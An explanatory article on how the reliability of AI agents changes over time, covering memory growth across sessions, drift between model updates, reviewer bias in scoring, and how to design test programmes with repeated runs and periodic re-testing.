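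Giving a strong model the whole history to read each time avoids much of the loss. At session 50, GPT-6 Luna answered 94% of questions about facts correctly this way, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97%. But GPT-6 Luna's accuracy at counting how often a value had changed still fell to near zero as the changes accumulated.

The histories are simulated, so these percentages may not apply to real users. The researchers think the test is probably too easy because it asks for each fact directly. When they asked an agent to do something that depended on a fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the memory systems they tried.

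AgingBench shows that an agent's failure rate can depend on how much has happened since its memory was last empty. When it does, testing the agent in a thousand first sessions doesn't establish how often it will fail in a fiftieth session.

### Reliability that moves between updates

A company that knows its agent's memory is growing can test for the effects, but other changes may not appear in its records. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. The firm's log shows three updates in that period that could have affected the agent's behaviour.

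The average score was almost flat, rising by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. Similarly, if an agent improved from 70 marks to 80 on one reviewer's scale while a second reviewer, who marks 20 lower, took over half of the recordings, the average would stay at 70.

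They could distinguish changes in the agent from differences between reviewers because the first reviewer had scored part of every batch, and her scores alone showed a similar rise. Complaints also suggested improvement, as support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

In the two batches after the April update, the overall score was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the two before, but critical failures, such as lost data or sound badly out of sync with the picture, were 4.7 percentage points more common. They rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings.

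Reliability also changed when the log showed no update. The largest jump in the adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the previous update. Zhang and Esposito could not determine the cause. Someone may have changed a setting the log did not cover, the supplier may have altered the model without changing its name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Between March and May, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%.

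A firm that re-tests only after its own updates would have missed this jump. To estimate how quickly old evidence loses its value, Zhang and Esposito treated reliability as drifting at random. The variance of a forecast made h weeks after the last batch is then:

P + q × h

P is the uncertainty remaining after the last batch, and q is the variance that each further week adds. The forecast's standard deviation for the overall score is 0.18 after four weeks and 0.30 after twelve. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April update, so the firm could no longer tell whether another change that large had happened.

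Five weeks is a rough estimate for one agent. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches give little information about the rate of drift. The score also changed in a few jumps rather than steadily, so a test result might stay accurate for months or be out of date the next day.

### What a test programme has to vary

Suppose a company wants evidence that its purchasing agent will fail on no more than 1% of day-long tasks during a year in service. By the rule of three, the company needs to observe about 300 day-long tasks without a failure. It could use hour-long tasks instead only if it knew how the failure rate changes with task length.

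Those 300 successes should come from different tasks. If the task alone determines the result, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks count as only 30 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. The company should still repeat some tasks, because a purchasing agent may have to place the same order every week.

Testing also needs to cover agents that have already been in use. A tester could copy the memory of an agent that has completed 50 or 200 sessions and start test runs from the copy, instead of waiting for a new agent to build up that much history. Some of those runs should include a changed price or a cancelled supplier, and others a change of model, because each can cause errors that a growing memory alone does not.

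The company then has to repeat the tests after every update, and at regular intervals even when its log shows no updates. To compare the results over time, it should have the same reviewer score at least part of every batch. If another AI model does the scoring, a new version of that model counts as a new reviewer.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. With 300 runs for each combination of four run lengths and three ages of memory, the full set takes 3,600 runs, and repeating it every fortnight would take more than 90,000 runs a year. A company could run the full set once and a smaller set each fortnight, but 50 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

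The company may find it easier to shorten the runs and the memory on which the forecast depends. If a person checks the agent's work every hour and the company clears the agent's memory every 20 sessions, the company can rely mainly on tests of hour-long runs and of memories up to 20 sessions old. The hourly check helps only if the person would notice a mistake in time to correct it. After each reset, someone has to tell the agent the suppliers' terms again.
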